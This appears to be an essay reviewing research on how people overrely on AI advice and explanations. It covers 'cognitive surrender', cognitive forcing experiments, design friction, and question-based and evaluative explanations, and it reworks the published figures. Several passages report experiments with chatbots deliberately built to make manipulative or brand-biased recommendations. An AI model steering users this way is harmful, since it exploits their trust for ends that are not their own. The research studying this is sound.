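Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies in which people made decisions with AI explanations, and check whether each human-AI team did better than either the person or the AI alone. In five cases the explanation allowed verification, and the team did better in all five. In the other 24 it did not, and the team did better in only three. In those three, the team also did better when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and could see the results when they did so. The test would be stronger if someone classified the explanations without knowing the results.

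A chart of the model's reasons is a weak check on its answer. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, and people who see an implausible one often explain it away. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, so a reader who spots a bad reason still has to work out the answer. In Jabbour's study, a clinician who understood that the model had looked at bone would have known not to trust it, but would still have had to diagnose the patient from scratch.

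Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions about single cases and think explanations may be more useful for finding faults in a model. But data scientists face a similar difficulty, since the plot of the income model can't show whether the people recorded as 38 are really 38.

### When the AI answers first

It's hard for people to doubt their first answer if they never form one. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that this can happen when people use AI. They add a "System 3" to Kahneman's two systems, artificial thinking outside the brain. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation.

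*Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from the test that includes the bat-and-ball problem. The researchers secretly varied whether an AI's answers were right, and participants accepted the wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. People who consulted a mistaken AI became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment for accuracy nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

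Explaining these results may not require a third system. In De Neys's formula, uncertainty stays low when the AI gives a strong answer and no other answer competes with it. In the cost-benefit account, copying an answer takes almost no effort. Shaw and Nave's distinctive idea is that the AI's answer can replace people's own thinking. If so, a better explanation may come too late, and having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's would be more useful.

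*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that bear on all three accounts. The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, but did not tell participants this.

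In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" or the equivalent 36 per cent of the time when they had no AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult one. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers, and the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In the other three experiments, they also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no deduction for declining to answer.

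| | No AI | AI | No AI, with payment | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly, study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Answered correctly, study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Answered correctly, study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

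Payment had some of the effects the cost-benefit account predicts. In study 3, people who stood to gain or lose money asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people who did not. In all three studies, payment made people with AI more accurate. In studies 3 and 4, it also made them slightly more willing to say "I don't know", but they still said it far less often than people without AI.

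In study 3, people with AI and payment answered 16 per cent of questions correctly, declined to answer 8 per cent and got the other 76 per cent wrong. They therefore lost an average of 6 cents a question, while people without AI lost about half a cent.

But participants can't weigh a risk they don't know about. Under these rules, it makes sense for them to answer whenever they are more than 50 per cent sure. Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in study 2, where people with AI and payment averaged 73.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 37.7 for people without AI. Given what they believed, most were probably right to answer. The cost-benefit account can therefore explain their choices, but only by taking their mistaken confidence as given, so it doesn't explain why a wrong answer from an AI was so convincing.

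The results are harder to explain by doubt. Without AI, people got more than a quarter of the questions right, so some of those with AI must have known the right answer or been able to reach it. The wrong advice should have conflicted with what they knew and made them less sure, but people with AI were far more confident. Perhaps they found the AI's answer so much stronger than their own that they felt little conflict, or perhaps they never formed an answer, as Shaw and Nave would expect. Marcoccia and colleagues did not ask people for their own answers before showing them the advice, so we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

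In study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people were just as reluctant to say "I don't know", so surrender does not depend on choosing to ask for help. Model explanations also often appear beside a prediction whether or not the reader wants them.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But delegating may have been sensible from the participants' point of view, since people used to newer AI models had some reason to expect good advice. When the researchers tried the questions on three such models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Payment may have improved accuracy because people looked up the answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did. The AI gave short answers to trivia questions, so the experiments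 show how people respond to advice, not how they read a chart.

### Finding reasons for the first answer

Even people who do stop to think may only look for reasons to keep their first answer. De Neys lists this kind of rationalization among the things people do when they deliberate. He cites a 1976 study in which the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason gave people different supposed solutions to a logic puzzle, some of them wrong, and asked them to justify the one they received. People readily did so, whichever solution they had.

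In experiments where people answered twice, participants could think for as long as they liked before giving their second answer, but they rarely replaced a wrong first answer with the right one. This suggests that extra time alone is usually not enough to correct a wrong answer. Some participants may have rationalized their first answer, while others may not have known how to solve the problem or may not have tried.

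Requiring people to write down their thoughts may not be enough either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues made some participants write a response to each warning about the chatbot. This group followed 63.0 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, which did not differ significantly from the rate among participants who only saw the warnings or those who saw none. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

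A search for reasons can help even when it fails. In De Neys's model, someone who tries to justify their first answer and can't becomes less sure of it and thinks further. This could easily happen with a maze, because nobody can justify a route that goes through a wall. It is less likely with a feature-importance chart, since Kaur and colleagues' participants could find reasons for almost any ranking.

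## Delays, first answers and advice on request

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that doctors' diagnostic errors very often come from biased judgement or from putting information together badly, rather than from a lack of knowledge. One remedy is to teach doctors about common biases through courses and simulations, but this relies on them remembering the lesson when they need it. Cognitive bias is also "a challenging area to understand and teach", according to O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*.

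Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick judgement and prompts analysis. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with chest pain and immediately thinks of heartburn. A checklist makes the doctor go through the dangerous causes one by one. A diagnostic time-out makes the doctor pause before acting on the first idea. A third version asks the doctor to rule out a particular alternative, such as a heart attack. In each case, the prompt to check comes from outside, so it works even if the doctor feels no doubt or would forget to check.

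Explanation researchers borrowed forcing strategies from medicine, where the evidence for them is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which forcing improved diagnosis more than teaching did. But *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of how ophthalmologists see attempts to reduce bias in AI-supported decisions, cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues that found forcing strategies ineffective against bias in diagnosis.

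Buçinca and colleagues chose three equivalents for AI advice: making people wait for the advice, having them answer before they see it, and showing it only on request. Earlier studies had found some support for each. Green and Chen (2019) found that people made better decisions when they saw an algorithm's recommendation after making their own, and Park and colleagues (2019) found that simply delaying a recommendation could help.

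The argument for advice on request is that people sometimes resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, and may be more open to advice they have asked for. This suggests that they would accept more advice, which isn't obviously desirable when the goal is to reduce overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues hoped that people who had asked for an explanation would also read it more carefully.

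### The meal experiment

To test the three designs, Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so a person who guessed would find the right ingredient 10 per cent of the time and get both choices right about 1 per cent of the time.

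A simulated AI helped with the task. It listed the ingredients it had recognized on the plate and suggested four replacements for the one with the most carbohydrates. As an explanation, it gave the carbohydrate reduction and the flavour similarity for each replacement. The similarity score came from a database of flavour molecules:

$$F_{AB} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of flavour molecules in the two foods. If one food has 40 molecules, the other has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 different molecules in all and the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. The AI ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of similarity and carbohydrate reduction, a kind of average that favours balance between the two. A food that scores 0.65 on both ranks above one that scores 0.5 on similarity and 0.8 on reduction (a harmonic mean of 0.62).

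Buçinca and colleagues intended these explanations to be comparable to those from methods such as SHAP. The explanations do reduce a suggestion to a few numbers, but those numbers compare foods, whereas a SHAP chart would show how much each input contributed to the AI's choice of ingredient.

The AI was wrong on three of the 12 scored questions in each set. The researchers made it overlook the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so it recommended replacing the one with the second most, which had few on these plates. For example, given a photo of chicken, rice and broccoli, the AI might list only chicken and broccoli and suggest replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared the list with the photo could see that the rice was missing. Few explanations in earlier experiments gave people such a good chance of catching a mistake.

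The experiment compared six designs:

| Design | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photo and the two lists of options |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion and explanation, immediately |
| Explanation with confidence | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion and explanation after 30 seconds |
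| Answer first | No advice until they had answered, then the suggestion and explanation and a chance to change the answer |
| On request | A button that revealed the suggestion and explanation |

Each person used two designs, chosen at random, with one practice question and 12 scored questions for each. Some people had one of three further designs, which the researchers were still exploring and did not report. Everyone earned $2.50, and the best performer in each of three recruitment batches earned another $3, so most people had little to gain from extra care. The researchers excluded another 49 people who chose ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55 per cent of the questions. All 49 scored zero and were probably clicking at random, but a test of a design meant for careless people should ideally include some of them.

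Buçinca and colleagues then put the two ordinary explanation designs in one group and the three forcing designs in another. In the table, "AI wrong" refers to the questions on which the AI's suggestion was wrong. People without AI answered the same questions.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
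| Followed the AI on the ingredient, AI wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Made some other mistake about it, AI wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Got both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

With ordinary explanations, people who could find the ingredient about half the time by themselves found it only 8 per cent of the time when the AI recommended the wrong one. Forcing raised this to 27 per cent and cut overreliance in choosing the ingredient from 64 to 48 per cent. Both differences were statistically significant. Forcing did not stop people from making their own mistakes, and it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice.

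The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers no basis for choosing among them. It also doesn't establish why they worked. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to wait form a guess and then check whether the explanation supports it. That would be slow thinking in Kahneman's sense. The effect of advice on request can be explained more simply, since people who don't press the button never see the wrong advice.

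The result for the answer-first design is the hardest to explain. These participants gave their first answer without the AI's help, so they should have been right about half the time, like people without AI. Unless this design did far better than the other two, many of them must have replaced a right answer with the AI's wrong one. Shaw and Nave's account suggests that people overrely on AI because they never form an answer of their own. If so, committing to an answer first should have protected these participants better than it did.

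Copying the AI every time would have given the right ingredient on 75 per cent of the questions. Both groups with AI scored well below that, so they must have missed many ingredients that the AI had correctly identified, and wrong advice can't explain all their errors.

### When forcing pays

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve performance overall, and it did not. Forcing made people much better at handling wrong advice, yet the totals were nearly identical, which implies that it made them worse at using right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the result in the same way, saying that forcing reduced reliance on correct predictions too. (In their cost-benefit terms, forcing changes how much effort a person has to spend.)

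The size of the loss follows from the published averages. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $w$ the share of ingredients people find when the AI is wrong, and $r$ the share they find when it is right. Then

$$\text{overall score} = (1-e)\,r + e\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{\text{overall score} - e\,w}{1-e}$$

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so $e$ is 0.25. For the two groups,

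$$r_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72, \qquad r_{\text{forcing}} = \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} = 0.67$$

Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong (27 against 8) and lost about 5 when it was right (67 against 72). If $G$ is the gain and $L$ is the loss, forcing improves the total when

$$e\,G > (1-e)\,L, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e > \frac{L}{G+L} = \frac{5}{24} \approx 0.21$$

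By this estimate, the break-even point for forcing is an AI error rate of about 21 per cent. The AI's error rate in the experiment was 25 per cent, slightly above that point, which is why the two groups finished close together.

The same method gives a score of about 40 per cent for people without AI on the questions the AI got right. With all six figures, one can estimate how each group would have done with a better or worse AI, assuming that people treated its advice in the same way:

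| AI's error rate | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 66% | 63% |
| 25% (the experiment) | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| 40% | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| 60% | 45% | 34% | 43% |

People do best with ordinary explanations when the AI is accurate and with cognitive forcing when it is mediocre. If the AI is wrong more than about 55 per cent of the time, they would do better without it. This assumes that people trust the AI equally at every error rate, which is less plausible at the extremes, because people who kept running into mistakes would presumably start to distrust it.

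This derivation is rough. The published scores are means statistically adjusted for differences between participants, so they need not add up exactly as raw percentages would. More importantly, the overall difference between 56 and 57 per cent was not significant. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true difference could easily lie between about 4.5 points against forcing and 6.5 points in its favour. The break-even point would be nearly 40 per cent at the first extreme, while at the second there would be none, because forcing would help even when the AI was right.

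The calculation also counts every mistake equally. If accepting wrong advice does $k$ times as much harm as wasting right advice, the condition becomes

$$e > \frac{L}{L + kG}$$

With $k = 4$, forcing would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 6 per cent. A hospital might accept that trade if the typical wrong suggestion would send a sick patient home and the typical wasted one would lead to an unnecessary scan. The extra time counts against forcing. A 30-second wait on each of 13 questions adds up to six and a half minutes, in a study where the whole 26-question session took 15 minutes on average.

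A designer could avoid much of the loss by forcing people to think only about the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI errs on 40 per cent of the hardest fifth of cases and 2.5 per cent of the rest, which is 10 per cent overall. With the gains and losses above, forcing people to think about every case would lower the total score by 2.6 points, while forcing them to think about only the hardest fifth would raise it by 0.9. Buçinca and colleagues propose adapting the forcing in this way, based on the AI's uncertainty and what is known about the person. This depends on the AI being less certain when it is likely to be wrong, and a model with a hidden fault may be most confident in the cases the fault affects. For example, nothing would make the income model with the false ages less certain about people recorded as 38.

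### Who benefits and who objects

People are said to dislike forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that, according to Buçinca, participants disliked the interventions, and later papers often repeat that the most effective designs got the worst ratings. The average ratings are much milder than this suggests. Participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

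| Statement | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People found the forcing designs somewhat more complex than ordinary explanations, which was the only significant difference between the two. They did not find the task harder, and they preferred forcing to having no AI.

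The stronger claim is based on correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But people who trust an AI will follow its wrong advice more often whatever the design, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between people rather than between designs.

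Buçinca and colleagues also measured Need for Cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, with a four-item questionnaire. They worried that forcing might mostly help people who were already doing well, so they split participants at the median score into a high and a low group.

| Results when the AI was wrong | High group, ordinary | High group, forcing | Low group, ordinary | Low group, forcing |
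|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI on the ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Made some other mistake about it | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Got both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Forcing significantly helped both groups find the ingredient. In the high group only, it also significantly reduced overreliance and significantly increased the share of fully correct answers. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think and could widen the gap between the two groups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites the finding among its reasons for treating Need for Cognition as a particularly relevant difference between people.

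The evidence for unequal benefit is weaker than that conclusion implies. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not show that the effects differ. The gains were 21 and 17 points for finding the ingredient, and 9 and 3 points for getting both choices right. Judging by the published standard errors, chance could easily account for either difference.

More surprisingly, the table shows that people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice 77 per cent of the time with ordinary explanations, against 50 per cent for people who don't. Their high Need for Cognition evidently did not protect them. The low-scoring group may have made more mistakes of its own, so fewer of its wrong answers happened to match the AI's. Overall, the high group got both choices right 44 per cent of the time and the low group 23 per cent.

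The ratings also differed between the two groups. Among people high in Need for Cognition, forcing lowered trust in the system from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use it from 3.75 to 3.44. Among people low in Need for Cognition, trust stayed at 3.93 and willingness to use the system rose slightly, though not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that this second group might tolerate and benefit from stricter forcing.

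Interviews with designers suggest the opposite. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, watched six designers use an AI tool to generate product ideas. The tool delivered its text normally, with every second word missing, one word at a time, or as a cryptic metaphor. Some designers used the slow version as thinking time, and one "came up with a few ideas while I was waiting". Another, who had copied the AI's text word for word when it was delivered normally, found all the altered versions annoying: "I want it to give me the ideas so I can move on."

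Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it. Six participants are too few to establish this. They also all went through the versions in the same order, with the metaphors last, so fatigue may explain why one designer gave up on the metaphors. The conclusion is still plausible, because someone who uses AI to save time will see a delay as a fault in the product and, unlike a participant in an experiment, can switch to another product.

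The type of friction matters too. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six types on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own response before the chatbot replied, much like answering first. Another hid the reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and in a third the chatbot answered only with questions. All six increased workload and the time people took, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The effects on memory of the material were less consistent. Chen and Gero also considered a long wait before each reply, but dropped it because it seemed disproportionate in a quick exchange and risked feeling punitive.

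When people can choose their tools, cognitive forcing has to be worth the annoyance. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to put up with friction. In consumer products and routine decisions, he said, "users typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when the demands would improve their decisions.

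### Three later tests

Three experiments from 2026 tested forcing on subjects other than meals. None is known to have used pictures. The experiments on writing plans and essays used text, and the published summary of the psychiatric experiment mentions no images. Even in the meal experiment, the pictures showed the food, while the explanations were lists and numbers. These results therefore provide little direct evidence on whether a delay or a first answer would make people read a heatmap or a SHAP chart more carefully.

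*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support in depression care, noted that researchers had not explored how forcing affects psychiatric decisions. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues then tested three forcing designs on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, forcing did not reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition. This fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues had worried about.

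Forcing may have failed because extra thought is unlikely to reveal a fault that isn't visible in the case at hand. In the meal experiment, a person who stopped to think could look at the photo and see the missing rice. But a biased recommendation about one patient may look reasonable, since the bias shows only when one compares many patients from different groups.

Changing the advice itself may help more in such cases. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI told them what to do, both groups chose the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the AI instead gave descriptive flags and left the choice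 of response to the participants, their decisions stayed unbiased. The flags required no extra step from participants, but no one has compared them with cognitive forcing in a single experiment.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no benefit from forcing in their own experiment on manipulative chatbots. Some participants learned about the manipulation in advance, and some of those also did a drafting exercise to make them engage with the material. Briefed participants flagged manipulation somewhat more often than others, but the exercise had no benefit beyond that of the briefing, and they followed the chatbot's recommendations about as often as people who had no help.

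When the chatbot favoured a brand, none of the people who had to respond in writing to each warning flagged the bias, and they followed its recommendations more often than any other group. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, but they wonder whether being made to reflect led people to rationalize their choice.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of forcing, in which a prompt gives people something specific to think about. Their 214 participants reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including a summary of product reviews and a rewrite of council minutes. For each, the AI showed a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a forcing prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers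 counted it as overreliance when the feedback didn't mention the mistake.

One group had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. A second group had to name the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions overrelied least and people who imagined a change overrelied most, and this was the only significant difference. Neither exercise, alone or combined, differed significantly from clicking "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but these figures show only that people who did it overrelied less than people who imagined a change. The test also treats each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than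 it is.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, is hard to reconcile with the first. In the raw results, feedback was most accurate in the assumptions group and least accurate in the group that imagined a change. The adjusted results reverse the order of all four groups, and the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group are less than half those in the group with no exercise. People were also less accurate on the flawed plans in the raw results but more accurate on them in the adjusted results.

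Adjustment can change a result, but it would be surprising for it to reverse so many at once. The second analysis may have counted inaccurate answers as accurate and vice versa. If so, the assumptions exercise would have had roughly twice the control's odds of accurate feedback, and the case for it would be much stronger than the raw comparison suggests. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

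If looking for assumptions does help, it may be because the exercise gives participants information. They could choose from a list of possible assumptions that a language model had written for each step, so they saw specific things that might be wrong. Those who imagined a change had to think of a problem themselves. Participants nevertheless rated imagining a change as more helpful. As in the meal experiment, people's opinions of a design were a poor guide to how well it worked.

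The third experiment tested whether effort matters or whether any delay is enough. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short essay on the four-day working week from summaries of four sources. They then judged, without help, eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew unsupported conclusions.

One group wrote without AI, and a second had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group began with a chatbot that guided their thinking, and could switch to the ordinary one, which would write text for them, only after another AI model judged that their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. A fourth group also began with the guiding chatbot, but each person got the ordinary one after the same number of minutes as someone in the third group, however much they had written. Comparing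 the last two groups should separate the effect of effort from the effect of waiting.

| Average | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by effort | Unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Messages to the chatbot | n/a | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the chatbot | n/a | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

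Among people with AI, the effort group judged the passages fastest. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, which all judged between 62 and 66 per cent of the passages correctly. The effort group spotted the flaw and named its type correctly in 44.2 per cent of the flawed passages, and the time group did so in 44.7 per cent. When people in the effort group spotted a flaw, they named its type correctly more often than people with the ordinary chatbot (90 against 78 per cent), but their advantage over the time group (84 per cent) fell just short of significance.

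The comparison between effort and time has other problems. Su and colleagues recruited the time group after the others had finished, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. Of its 94 members, 14 never got the access they were due because the timer malfunctioned. Another 20 never got it because they finished too early or had been matched with someone who never unlocked the ordinary chatbot.

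Only about half of the people who unlocked the ordinary chatbot used it. Roughly four-fifths of the messages in both groups went to the guiding chatbot. The lock may therefore have mattered less than the kind of help people had before it opened, and people might have written much the same essays with the guiding chatbot and no lock.

Su and colleagues also measured something different from overreliance, since their participants judged the passages when they could no longer use the chatbot, with the sources in front of them and an instruction to look for flaws. Buçinca and colleagues make the related point that asking people to predict what a model will do is itself a strong form of forcing, because nobody can do it without paying attention to the model. People may therefore read explanations much more carefully in experiments that use this task than they would at work.

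## Explanations that leave part of the reasoning to the reader

Some designers change the content of an explanation so that readers have to work something out for themselves. Cognitive forcing changes only when people see the explanation or what they must do before seeing it.

An invented loan application illustrates their designs. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above 25 per cent. The average applicant's chance is 20 per cent. This applicant's large debts add 14 percentage points and a new job adds 6, but a good income subtracts 10. The model therefore predicts 30 per cent and recommends refusal. On an ordinary feature-importance chart, the loan officer sees a bar for each of these three factors next to the recommendation.

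### Leaving out a step

A partial explanation shows only some of the steps towards the AI's answer. The officer might see the bars for debt and the new job, with an empty space where the bar for income should be. Designers hope that filling the gap will make people think about the case and notice if the AI's answer doesn't fit.

In earlier research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize, people who saw part of the AI's solution relied on wrong answers less than people who saw no explanation. But people who saw the complete solution did better still.

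The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues can explain why the complete solution did better. Suppose the task is finding the shortest route through a network, and the AI's route has three legs with lengths of 4, 3 and 5, or 12 in all. A reader who finds a route of length 10 knows that the AI is wrong. If the AI shows only the first two legs, the reader has to work out the third before comparing the two routes, which makes checking harder without making a mistake any easier to catch.

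A complete loan chart is much less useful for checking, because even all three bars can't show whether the applicant will repay. Hiding one bar probably won't help. People can complete a route from the network in front of them, but the missing income bar describes the model, not the applicant. An officer who sees the average and the prediction can calculate it by subtraction (30 − 20 − 14 − 6 = −10) without thinking about the applicant.

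### Turning the explanation into a question

A question can point out a possible flaw and leave the reader to judge it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces an example in which the statement said that government action cannot achieve equality of opportunity and that Britain had repealed its 2010 equality bill. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill meant that other government actions would fail too.

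People who saw such questions were significantly better at recognizing flawed statements than people who got no feedback. They also did better than people who saw ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions made people want more information before deciding.

The wording may explain part of the improvement, since asking "does it follow?" about a bad argument strongly hints that it doesn't. Growing more suspicious of every statement could also produce the reported gain, which was for flawed statements, but it would lead people to wrongly reject more valid ones. Because the AI was always right, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a question suggests a flaw that isn't there.

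*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a feature-importance chart into a question. LIME, a tool similar to SHAP, calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction. Software then gives a language model the inputs for and against the prediction, and prompts it to ask why the user would go ahead despite the inputs against it. The loan officer might see "Why would you refuse this applicant despite their good income?" This question draws attention to the one bar that points the other way. In De Neys's account, this kind of competing intuition should start deliberation.

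Fischer and colleagues also built a prototype for choosing treatments for chronic back pain. It showed five prepared questions beside bar charts of how well three treatments were likely to work. One was whether the patient's expectation of recovery could be changed from "no" to "yes", since this would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23 to 46 per cent. Another was when and where on the spine the patient had already had surgery.

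Six spine specialists who tried the prototype generally thought the questions would not help them reflect much. Some questions covered things they always considered, such as earlier operations, and others covered things they thought less important, such as age. But they thought questions could remind a tired clinician to check something, or help a novice understand the system.

The question about earlier surgery shows how a good question can lead the reader to information that the model lacked. The model lowers the predicted benefit of surgery for anyone who has had an operation before, but a specialist might disregard one from 20 years ago. Similarly, a loan officer who has to find out when the applicant's debts fall due may learn that the largest one ends next month, which the bars don't show.

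Automatically generated questions can also mislead. A few that the language model wrote for Fischer and colleagues mentioned facts that were not in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. The specialists wanted questions they could answer and act on, which rules out many questions about how a model works.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing the recommendation altogether. He imagines two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any other option you raise. Miller thinks current AI explanations resemble Bluster, and he calls tools that resemble Prudence "evaluative AI".

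Miller's main argument is that ordinary explanations answer the wrong question. The loan officer wants to know whether the applicant will repay, and would naturally think of possible outcomes and look for evidence about each. The chart instead explains why the model predicted 30 per cent. He also argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one possibility.

Evaluative AI is meant to help experts assess options without suppressing their intuition. Miller warns against replacing fast thinking with slow, citing a 2003 study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition worked better than systematic hypothesis testing for diagnosing digestive diseases. He thinks experts use intuition to find a few likely options and then use both kinds of thinking to assess them.

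Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a display. For each possible answer $h$ and each fact $x$, they calculate a weight of evidence:

$$W_h(x) = \log\frac{\Pr(x \text{ when } h \text{ is true})}{\Pr(x \text{ when } h \text{ is false})}$$

Here $\Pr$ is the probability of seeing the fact. The weight is positive if the fact is more common when $h$ is true, and negative if it is less common.

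With only two possible outcomes, showing a column of weights for each outcome adds little to an ordinary chart, because the second column repeats the first with the signs reversed. If large debts are three times as common among people who default as among people who repay, their weight is log 3, or 1.1, in favour of default and −1.1 in favour of repayment.

The display becomes more informative with three outcomes. Suppose a new model predicts whether the applicant will pay on time, pay late or default, and learned from equal numbers of each. Large debts appear in 10 per cent of the loans paid on time, 30 per cent of those paid late and 40 per cent of the defaults. For default, the other two groups average 20 per cent, so the weight is log(40/20), or 0.69. If the corresponding figures are 50, 45 and 20 per cent for a good income, and 20, 30 and 40 per cent for a new job, the officer sees this:

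| Weight of evidence | Pays on time | Pays late | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large debts | −1.25 | +0.18 | +0.69 |
| Good income | +0.43 | +0.25 | −0.86 |
| New job | −0.56 | 0.00 | +0.47 |
| Total | −1.38 | +0.43 | +0.30 |

An ordinary tool would recommend "pays late" and explain only that column, so the officer would not see that nearly as much evidence supports default.

The officer can also decide how much each fact should matter. Le and colleagues add a multiplier to each weight, and their example is a doctor who ignores evidence based on dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion. If the officer knows that the applicant's new job is a promotion at the same firm, they can set its weight to zero. The total for default then falls to −0.17, while late payment stays at 0.43.

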